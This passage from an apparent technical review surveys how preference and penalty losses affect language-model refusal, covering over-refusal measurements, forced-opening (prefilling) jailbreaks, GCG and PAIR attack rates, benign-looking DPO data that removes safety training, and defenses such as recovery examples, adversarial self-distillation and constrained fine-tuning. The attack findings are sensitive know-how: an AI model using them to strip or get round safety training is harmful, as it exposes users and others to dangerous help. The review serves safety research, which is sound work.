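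Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. In their analysis, a penalty makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the curvature is highest. They compute each update at slightly shifted output-layer weights, which damps this growth with almost no extra computation. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this method made preferred answers more likely and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability.

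The one-token experiments suggest that likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect (the movement of probability toward an already likely output) are different, though Luo and colleagues treat them as the same thing. Their theory keeps the hidden vectors fixed, in which case a DPO step on "No" and "Never" can only make "No" more likely. The theory therefore doesn't explain why "Yes" gained probability, though their remedy may still help against both effects.

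### What the penalty does over a whole training run

Theories of displacement and squeezing describe the effect of a single training update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this effect may not last, especially when another part of the loss also changes the same weights. This objection applies less to the refusal experiment, which measured models after training.

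To separate the two halves of a loss, they developed a method called endpoint probing. They let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts and call these answers the endpoints. Then they go back to saved copies of the model from earlier in training. For each copy, they ask whether one small update on the penalty alone would make the endpoints more likely. The score is the product of two gradients:

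score = ∇(loss on the endpoints) · ∇(part of the training loss)

A score is positive if this part of the loss moves the model toward the answers it will eventually give, and negative if it moves the model away from them. Because gradients add, the scores of the reward half and the penalty half sum to the score of the whole loss. The scores almost perfectly tracked the real effect of single updates in both DPO and PPO.

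PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods. The model writes answers during training, and these methods make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

| Training | Reward half | Penalty half |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, which has only a penalty | – | Toward the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Toward | No clear effect |
| DPO, new kinds of prompts | Toward at first, away later | Away at first, toward later |
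| PPO and GRPO | Toward | Away |

A penalty used alone can steer a model toward stable answers that nobody specified. In DPO, the penalty at first acts more like a regularizer, keeping the model from following the preferred answers too closely. It shapes the model's answers only later, and only on prompts unlike those in training. In PPO and GRPO, it mostly offsets the half of training that rewards answers, which may keep the model trying alternatives.

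The penalty can be useful even when its score is negative. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty half of DPO early in training, or the reward half late in training, the models won fewer comparisons. They then built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the reward to the penalty, and it beat the standard method. These results seem slightly at odds, since the schedule weakens each half at the stage where removing it did harm. A gradual shift may do less harm than removal.

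Both halves of DPO shape the endpoints, so the method measures agreement with the result of training, not whether that result was good. The DPO experiments also didn't involve refusals. They trained on general preference data and used separate helpfulness prompts as the new kind. The finding about new prompts is still relevant to safety, because it means the penalized half of DPO can affect how a model responds to kinds of requests that the developer never included in training.

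### Learning from wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, report more encouraging results from using a penalty alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program checked them. One version rewarded only correct solutions, and another penalized only wrong ones.

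The penalty-only version worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning, although it never rewarded a correct solution. After this training, Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. GRPO, which learns from both correct and incorrect solutions, reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Before this training, the model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking on, so the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

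Rewarding only correct solutions did worse on this model, with no improvement. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it raised first-attempt accuracy, but the trained model did worse than its untrained version when given more than eight attempts. It used only a few ways of solving each problem, while the penalty-only model's solutions stayed almost as varied as before training.

Gradient ascent, also a pure penalty, badly damaged models in research on unlearning. Part of the difference is the size of the push. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on the logit of a wrong token with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The penalty therefore barely moves ordinary words that the model is sure of or tokens that are already rare. The model also wrote the wrong solutions itself, so training seldom penalized text that the model would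 never produce.

The effect also depends on which other answers were already likely, because they receive the probability removed from the rejected one. When a capable model is given a mathematics problem, these include the right answer. If the request is harmful and the model has just learned not to refuse it, the likely alternative may be to comply.

### Questions with a "not" in them

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared likelihood training, unlikelihood training and DPO on the same task. Models were asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where a good answer is a city other than Madrid. When eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time.

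The researchers then trained Gemma 3-12B to do better. The table gives results on new questions from the dataset used in training. The last column is the share of all cases with a changed answer of the right type, calculated by multiplying the first two columns.

| Training | Answer changed | Right type, among changed answers | Diversity of answers | Changed and right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
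| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 58.0% |
| Likelihood | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 96.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 42.8% |
| Their own method | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost completely removed the original answer, as their losses are designed to do, but about half of the replacements were of the wrong type. By the measure in the last column, both methods left the model worse than no training. DPO did worst, even though its loss includes a preferred answer as well as a penalty. On five other benchmarks, more than 40% of the changed answers were of the wrong type with both methods. The untrained model changed its answer less often on these benchmarks, so the share of answers that were both changed and of the right type rose from about 45% to about 52% with either method, compared with about 86% for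 likelihood training. General ability hardly changed under any method, so a standard capability test would not have revealed the problem.

Likelihood training failed differently, by teaching the model a stock reply rather than how to exclude an answer. A diversity of 8.0% means that, within each type, a single answer made up about 92% of the model's responses. When that answer was also the one to avoid, the trained model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, compared with 34.2% for the original model. Safety-trained models can similarly learn one fixed refusal.

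The researchers' own method specifies where the probability should go. It enlarges the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's logits until another answer scores higher by a sufficient margin. They then train the model toward the resulting probabilities, with a further term that discourages changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

DPO's failure here closely resembles the SORRY-Bench result if we count refusal as a "type" of answer, though this is only an analogy. In both cases, penalizing certain wording removes that wording and often the type of answer it belonged to.

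### Making refusals the rejected answer

Developers sometimes deliberately penalize refusals to reduce over-refusal. For a harmless request, they use a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. The training is meant to affect only harmless requests, and the main risk is that the model also becomes more willing to help with harmful ones.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) warn in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that harmless-looking preference data of this kind can remove a model's safety training. They also tested an ordinary attempt to reduce over-refusal, using DPO on the safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B had wrongly refused, and the model became far more willing to answer.

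| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts refused | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 11.3% | 87.3% |

The improvement amounts to 21 of 250 safe prompts, and the model had apparently trained on those prompts. The damage appeared on harmful requests that were not in the training data. The judge rated the content of the answers, so missing apologies don't explain the damage. In a check on 288 answers, the judge's ratings matched each of two people's ratings more often (82% and 81%) than the two people's ratings matched each other (76%).

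The likely reason is that the model already gave helpful answers to harmless requests a high probability. Training could raise that probability only slightly, so the easiest way to widen the gap between helpful answers and refusals was to make refusals less likely. In a similar run, refusals of harmful requests became less likely in step with the refusals that the training penalized.

A comparison of gradients also supports this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the DPO gradient had a similarity of 0.16 to the gradient for answering harmful requests and −0.14 to the gradient for refusing them. For a method that trained only on agreeable answers, the similarities were 0.07 and 0.01. These values are small, but they suggest that training on agreeable answers alone leaves refusal mostly unchanged, while DPO's penalty on rejected answers works directly against it.

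Yoon, Jeung and colleagues also ran a control, similar to Welleck and colleagues' test with random tokens, in which they replaced the rejected refusals with another kind of rejected answer. GPT-4o then answered 21% of harmful requests, compared with 59% when training penalized refusals and about 12% originally. Roughly a fifth of the increase therefore came from preference training in general, and the rest depended on the rejected answer being a refusal.

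Other studies found much smaller side effects. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used DPO to train models on 10,000 pairs of answers to harmless prompts, with a refusal as the rejected answer, and 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts, with a refusal as the preferred answer. The models had already been fine-tuned on a mix of helpful answers and refusals. The table gives refusal rates on about 12,000 Arabic prompts before and after DPO.

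| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% to 16.3% | 92.3% to 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% to 17.9% | 92.8% to 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% to 13.7% | 92.4% to 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% to 31.3% | 92.8% to 96.2% |

Three models refused fewer harmful prompts, by 3 to 7 points. One of the three, ALLaM, still refused almost as many harmless prompts as before. Llama refused more prompts of both kinds, although half of its training pairs penalized refusing. Zbib and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Fanar, from this comparison because they had only a stand-in for its result.

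Not every lost refusal becomes a harmful answer. Two people labeled a sample of answers from across the study and found 44 answers to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused and 4 steered the user toward something safe. If the same proportions held after DPO, a little over half of the lost refusals would have become clearly harmful answers.

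Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, report no loss of safety. They used an evolutionary search to write 3,000 harmless instructions that models tend to refuse, such as a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe. Preference training on these reduced over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 46%, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results are hard to reconcile with the 87.3% in the test by Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, which used a model of the same family and size. The two projects used different numbers and kinds of prompts and produced the answers differently, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

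The harmful pairs are the most plausible safeguard in the Arabic study because they train the model to keep refusing some requests, whereas the XSTest pairs trained it only against refusing. However, no experiment here varied the harmful pairs alone, and such pairs can also increase over-refusal. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO aimed at safety made a model safer but lowered its accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.8% to 80.7%. With preference pairs chosen by a more standard method, safety reached 100% but accuracy on that test fell to 51.8%.

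Refusals of harmful and harmless requests seem hard to train separately. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why. Training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals produced very similar gradients, concentrated in a few directions. They then took harmless requests that sound risky and computed one gradient for refusing each request and another for helping. The gradients from harmful requests were closer to the gradient for refusing than to the one for helping.

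This has a direct consequence for each update. After a small step of size η on harmful examples, the log-probability of refusing the harmless request, minus that of helping with it, changes by about

η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

where each g is a gradient of the ordinary likelihood loss. If g_harmful is closer to g_refuse, as Chen and colleagues found, the result is positive, and learning to refuse harmful requests makes the model more inclined to refuse harmless ones. The same overlap would explain why a penalty on refusing harmless requests spreads to harmful ones.

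Their alternative trains on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, without penalizing refusals. Before applying an update from a harmless request that sounds risky, it removes the part of the update that lies in the directions most associated with refusing. It also trains the model to keep its hidden vectors for harmful and risky-sounding harmless requests further apart. Compared with the second-best method in each case, this improved results on over-refusal by up to 14% and on safety by up to 1.2%.

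## Whether refusal survives a change of opening words

A language model that begins an answer with "I cannot" will nearly always go on to refuse, because few texts that open that way then fulfill the request. If safety training makes such openings likely enough after harmful requests, the model can refuse without learning much about how to continue an answer that starts differently.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first released in 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

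### Measuring how deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues first checked that the shortcut exists. They gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, and supplied the first words of each answer. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether the completed answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
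|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few opening words made a model without safety training look almost safe. The safety-trained chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out whether safety training takes the shortcut, they paired each request with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in that answer, the chat model and its base version both predicted the next token from the request and the harmful text so far. The distance between the two predictions is the KL divergence:

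Σ p_chat(v) · log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much larger at the first few positions than later. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same continuation as the model without safety training.

A low probability for a whole harmful answer doesn't show that refusal would survive a change of opening words. Suppose training lowers the probability of the answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, at one. The product of these probabilities is zero, but the model would write the rest of the answer if the first token were already there. An away loss that depends only on the whole answer's probability would be at its minimum in this case.

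Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training changes little beyond the opening words of a response. People who write example answers don't start helping with a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings for training to correct.

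### Training on recovery examples

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each of which starts with a piece of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. In half the training draws the harmful piece was empty, and in the rest it was 1 to 100 tokens long. The loss was ordinary likelihood on the refusal, with no penalty on the harmful text. They mixed in harmless instructions, answered by the original model, to preserve the model's other behavior.

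They then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The test openings resembled the training ones, so a large improvement here is unsurprising. The model's resistance to attacks that work differently is better evidence. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the rate of harmful answers under unusual sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. General ability barely changed across six tests, though none was designed to measure over-refusal. Later fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the model's safety.

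Zhao and colleagues later combined recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers in a method called DOOR. Most of its improvement came from the examples.

### Later explanations and other ways to go deeper

Two later papers explain the shortcut through how models generate text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a model tends to continue whatever it has started, so a base model is already confident about how a refusal continues. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds that training gradients concentrate on the early tokens. These findings fit together because likelihood training produces only a small gradient for a token the model already expects, so nearly all of the learning happens at the opening, where the refusal is still unlikely. The second paper calls this pattern inevitable, which seems too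 strong, since recovery examples change it by placing refusals at later positions, where they are also unlikely.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured depth differently, by comparing the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers before and after safety training. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. This made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model with the baseline method, and about 8,100 times less likely with staged training. The staged models also did better when testers forced an unsafe opening. However, the 8,100 figure measures how much less likely the tokens of a particular text became, not what the model would write instead.

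A model that continues a harmful opening may still represent the text as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The model's internal activity at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless content, much more so than its activity at the surrounding words.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early, but its model first assesses the request and writes a decision, which then controls the answer. The difference from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterward. This design removes the dependence on a stock apology, but the answer still depends on a few early positions.

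### Distributional adversarial training

Training that rewards one fixed refusal and penalizes harmful answers may teach a model little more than that refusal. The clearest evidence comes from models trained with distributional adversarial training (DAT). Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues designed DAT to cover natural rewordings of harmful requests, which earlier adversarial training often missed (*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, 2026).

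DAT starts with a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful requests, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best. They then applied continuous adversarial training (CAT) to these prompts, with its embedding attacks and its toward and away losses. They removed the cut-offs on those losses and added a term that kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original ones.

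The method protected models against a wide range of attacks. On Llama-3-8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded for 36% of test requests, compared with 88% for CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 93%. Both parts of the method contributed to this protection. Without the embedding attacks, the Llama model still resisted most of the diffusion-written prompts, but an attack that makes many small random changes to the text succeeded for 88% of requests.

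### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues asked what such a model does once an answer has started to comply. Their method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked request and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the original request without the attack. At every position in the student's answer, training moves the student's prediction for the next token toward the teacher's. The loss at each position is

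Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Training uses only answers that a judge rates harmful, so it concentrates on the points where the student is going wrong. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts, which both copies see unchanged.

Unlike a penalty, this loss specifies where the probability should go. In the invented example below, the student is partway through a harmful answer. The last two columns show the probabilities training would reach if it could set all three freely.

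| Next token | Student | Teacher | After a penalty on the first token | After ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | near 0 | 0.20 |
| Continues it in other words | 0.08 | 0.10 | above 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Turns back to a refusal | 0.02 | 0.70 | below 0.20 | 0.70 |

The penalty favors the other harmful wording over the refusal because that wording was already four times as likely. ASD is minimized when the student matches the teacher, so it depends on a teacher that refuses. For Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues added an instruction telling the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

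Training ran for five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B and seven on Llama-3-8B. Each round used a new pool of attacks built against the current version of the model. The training and test sets contained different harmful requests.

### One refusal or many

A model may refuse more often because refusals in general have become more likely, or because one particular refusal sentence has. To tell these apart, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of texts, without having it generate anything. The set included each model's own most frequent refusals, refusals typical of other models, 24 generic refusals and some harmful answers. The table gives the change from the original model in average log-probability per token, over at most the first 16 tokens of each text.

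| Model | Its own usual refusal | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

DAT made one refusal template more likely ("Sorry, I can't do that" for the Qwen model) and nearly every other way of refusing less likely. ASD made all three groups of refusals more likely, as expected if the model had become more inclined to refuse in general.

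Training a model on one opening normally causes some narrowing, because making that opening more likely takes probability from the others. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained Llama for one round on refusals without any penalty. That model's own refusals rose by 0.63 while generic ones fell by 0.48, so the penalty is not the only cause of narrowing. DAT's changes were far larger, plausibly because of its away loss. Without cut-offs, log p can keep falling indefinitely, and a drop of 105.8 per token is far more than is needed to prevent harmful answers. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

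### The forced-opening test

To measure recovery, Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected 59 compliant answers that the original Qwen model had written to 30 harmful requests. They gave each trained model the plain request and the first 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of one of these answers. The model then wrote eight continuations, and the share that refused is an estimate of its recovery probability.

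They judged each continuation without the supplied opening and sorted it into one of four groups:

- Compliance, if a StrongREJECT judge scored it above 0.5.
- Explicit refusal, if it contained a listed refusal phrase.
- Broken output, if it stopped almost at once or mostly repeated itself.
- Deflection, if it was none of these.

Both the DAT and ASD versions of Qwen almost always refused when no opening was forced. With a forced opening of eight tokens, the DAT model almost never refused directly. It complied in a minority of cases but mostly produced broken output, such as one token repeated over and over. The ASD model kept a substantial share of its refusals. It refused more often than the DAT model with forced openings of every length tested, although the gap narrowed as the openings grew longer.

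A low recovery probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harmful answers. The DAT model had lost the harmful continuation without learning a good replacement, similar to what happened when unlearning with gradient ascent produced gibberish.

ASD did not show the same advantage on Llama, where Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 55 compliant answers. After eight supplied tokens, both versions complied in 9% of cases, but the DAT model refused explicitly in 16%, compared with 6% for ASD. After 16 tokens, ASD complied slightly more often, at 13% compared with 11%. The evidence that ASD teaches a model to recover thus comes from one of the two models. The ASD models often decline indirectly, so the phrase list may also have missed some of their refusals, which would then have been counted as deflections.

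### What a loss leaves undetermined

Akhondzadeh and colleagues offer two propositions to explain why training may not teach recovery. Both start from the fact that a loss computed on fixed answers depends only on the model's predictions at positions in those answers.

If a compliant opening appears in none of the training answers, two models can have exactly the same training loss even though one always refuses after that opening and the other never does. Their ordinary refusal rates differ by at most the probability of writing that opening. If a model writes it once in 10,000 answers, the rates differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the difference.

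In the second case, training includes a compliant opening but only penalizes one next token after it. DAT's away loss does this at each position in a harmful answer. The penalty is smallest when that token has zero probability, and it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a refusal or to another harmful wording.

Both proofs assume that training can set the model's prediction after each opening independently of the others. Real networks violate this assumption because all their predictions depend on the same weights. If it held, a model trained to refuse 100 requests would learn nothing about any other request. Contrary to the assumption, Qi and colleagues' 256 recovery examples helped with new openings. ASD also helped with openings from answers that the trained model had not written.

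The propositions therefore show that these losses don't guarantee recovery, though a particular network may still recover. Shared weights can make recovery more or less likely. They extended recovery to new openings in Qi and colleagues' experiment, but in Razin and colleagues' experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

A third result, specific to ASD, is that after any opening, the student's and the teacher's recovery probabilities differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the divergence between their predictions, summed over the rest of the answer. If K is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.10. But an average divergence of just 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56 over 256 tokens, which puts the bound above 1, too loose to be useful. ASD's training loss also averages over tokens and leaves out some of the divergence, so a low loss doesn't ensure a small K.

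### Robustness and its cost

The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered, and the share of 100,000 answers to harmful requests taken up by the most common answer.

| Model | Any attack succeeded | Harmless prompts answered | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100% | 84.0% | 0.03% |
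| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 99.66% |
| Qwen, ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 0.01% |
| Qwen, DAT and then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 99.89% |
| Llama, original | 100% | 80.0% | 2.37% |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 99.74% |
| Llama, ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 4.75% |

ASD resisted attacks better than DAT, but the size of its advantage on Qwen is uncertain. Most of that advantage came from the PAIR attack, which succeeded against the DAT model on 35% of requests in these tests but on none in Hu and colleagues' tests. With Hu and colleagues' version of PAIR, the overall attack success rate against DAT was 18%, close to the 14% against ASD. The ASD model had also been trained on PAIR attacks, though for different requests.

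The most robust model gave almost the same sentence every time. A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognize harmful requests or has learned a template.

Over-refusal is the main remaining problem. On Qwen, the ASD model refused 80% of harmless questions in the XSTest category "safe targets", compared with 4% for the original model and 36% for DAT. For questions using words with both a violent and a harmless meaning, as in "killing" a computer process, the ASD model refused 68%, the original model 8% and DAT 20%. The ASD model tended to start by calling the request inappropriate and rarely refused flatly. In one case it then gave the commands for ending the process anyway. This suggests that the model was reacting to alarming words, much as Kim and Kim's models learned to refuse questions containing "shoot".

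After one round of training, the Llama model answered 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its training data included harmless prompts, and none when it didn't. The final Llama model answered only 44.0%, even though half of the harmless prompts in its training data sounded risky. The models' refusals became more varied and they resisted attacks better, but they did not get better at judging which requests to refuse.

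### Constraining a few tokens during later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can make it less safe, even when the data is harmless. If safety depends on a few tokens, protecting those tokens should help preserve it, and it did in several experiments.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for tokens that safety training had made more likely. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version on safe answers to harmful requests and selected the 50 tokens whose probability rose most on average. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide" and the comma.

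They then changed the logits of these tokens in the base model while it answered harmful requests:

| Change to 50 tokens | Harmful answers, safety tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise each logit by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising the logits nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it multiplies each token's odds by about 148 at every step. This could easily distort the text, and an incoherent answer also counts as safe. The blocking result is more informative about refusal phrases. When all 50 tokens were blocked, harmful answers rose by only 8 percentage points, so in most cases something other than these words was preventing them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety-trained model depends strongly on these tokens, but they ran this test on the base model.

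Their fine-tuning method, PACT, keeps the model's predictions for the 50 tokens close to those of the original safety-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples mixed with 500 harmful ones, adding the parts of the method one at a time:

| Constraint during fine-tuning | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 83.7% |
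| On all tokens | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| On the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| With more weight on the most important ones | 51.5% | 18.9% |
| With a reference that ignores the request | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| With that reference fading later in the answer | 13.5% | 5.8% |

Classification accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.9% throughout. Choosing the 50 tokens helped somewhat, but most of the remaining improvement came from changing the reference. In a harmful training example, the original model's predictions also shift toward compliance, because its input includes the harmful request and the start of the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the original model's predictions from the answer text alone, which are a better guide to safe behavior.

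Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, constrained even fewer tokens, chosen from "I", "cannot" and "can't". At every position, they added to the loss the squared difference between each chosen token's logits in the original and fine-tuned models. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without the constraint, 31.7% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. The rate was 0.0% with only "I" constrained and 0.6% with only "cannot" constrained. When all the training examples were harmful, constraining either token reduced the rate from 62.3% to zero. On Llama-3, the rate was 47.3% without a constraint, 13.5% with "I" constrained, 7.7% with "cannot" and 4.0% with both.

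Holding the logits of random tokens in place also made the model safer in their tests, which weakens the evidence that refusal words are special. All logits at a position depend on the same hidden vector, so if the output vectors stay fixed, constraining any one logit also limits how far that vector can move. The constraint doesn't fix the token's probability, which falls if all the other logits rise. Much of the benefit may come from keeping the whole model closer to its original state.

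Qi and colleagues protected positions instead of particular words. Their loss multiplies the ordinary likelihood gradient by

2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is a token's current probability divided by its probability in the original safety-trained model. This is the mirror image of the weight in negative preference optimization (NPO), because the push fades as a token becomes more likely than before. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. For a token that has become ten times more likely, the weight is 0.02 at positions two to five and 0.89 later in the answer.

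After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 4.6% of harmful requests with this loss, compared with 88.9% without it. In fine-tuning on harmless summarization data, the loss reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and hardly affected summary quality. It lowered accuracy on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. The protection was weaker in Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, where the model still gave harmful answers to 45.5% of HarmBench requests after the news-classification training and 80.0% after similar training on mathematics.

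### A token that means "refuse"

Developers can also deliberately tie refusal to a token. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added a special token to the start of every refusal in the training data and a different one to the start of every ordinary answer. The trained model starts each response by predicting one of the two. Developers can then change the refusal rate without retraining by setting a probability threshold above which the model begins with the refusal token.

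They trained Llama-3-8B this way and tested it on 1,379 questions. The questions that called for a refusal were harmful or incomplete, or asked for something the model couldn't do. With a threshold of 0.1, the model refused 95.0% of incomplete questions, up from 90.7%, but the rate of wrong refusals also rose, from 13.3% to 22.8%.

Using a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of them raised correct refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in one category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrong refusals stayed at about 12%. Completely suppressing one category's token usually reduced refusals only in that category. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinion. When Jain and colleagues suppressed the token for these requests, the model often produced another category's token and still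 refused.

The special token works because training has linked it to complete refusals, but the link is imperfect. A judge counted 1,019 of the answers after the refusal token as refusals and 29 as ordinary answers. Of the answers after the other token, 46 were refusals and 277 were ordinary answers. Many of the 29 began with a disclaimer, such as saying that the model has no personal opinions, and then answered the question. The link between ordinary refusal phrases and actual refusal can be much weaker. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* that models can keep their refusal phrases after fine-tuning and still lose much of their tendency to refuse.

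## What changes inside the model when refusal changes

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Researchers examine the model's hidden vectors to find out which.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest method compares two groups of requests, such as harmful and harmless ones. Researchers average the hidden vectors of each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and they score a new request by how far its hidden vector lies along it. Similarly, a probe is a small classifier that learns to distinguish the groups using only their hidden vectors.

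Both methods can pick up something other than the intended concept. Because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful requests in such a dataset, a direction that separates them from harmless ones might reflect harmfulness or just the upcoming refusal. A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. To check, researchers shift the hidden vectors along the direction while the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether its behavior changes as predicted.

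*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made this approach central to research on refusal. In its experiments, a single direction strongly influenced whether models refused. Many researchers then treated the same direction as a measure of whether a model represented a request as harmful. Later work has mostly revised this interpretation.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

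In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared hidden vectors at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers that follow the request.

| Request | Most similar at the end of the request | Most similar at the end of the prompt |
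|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that it answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests that the model answered | Harmful requests that it refused |

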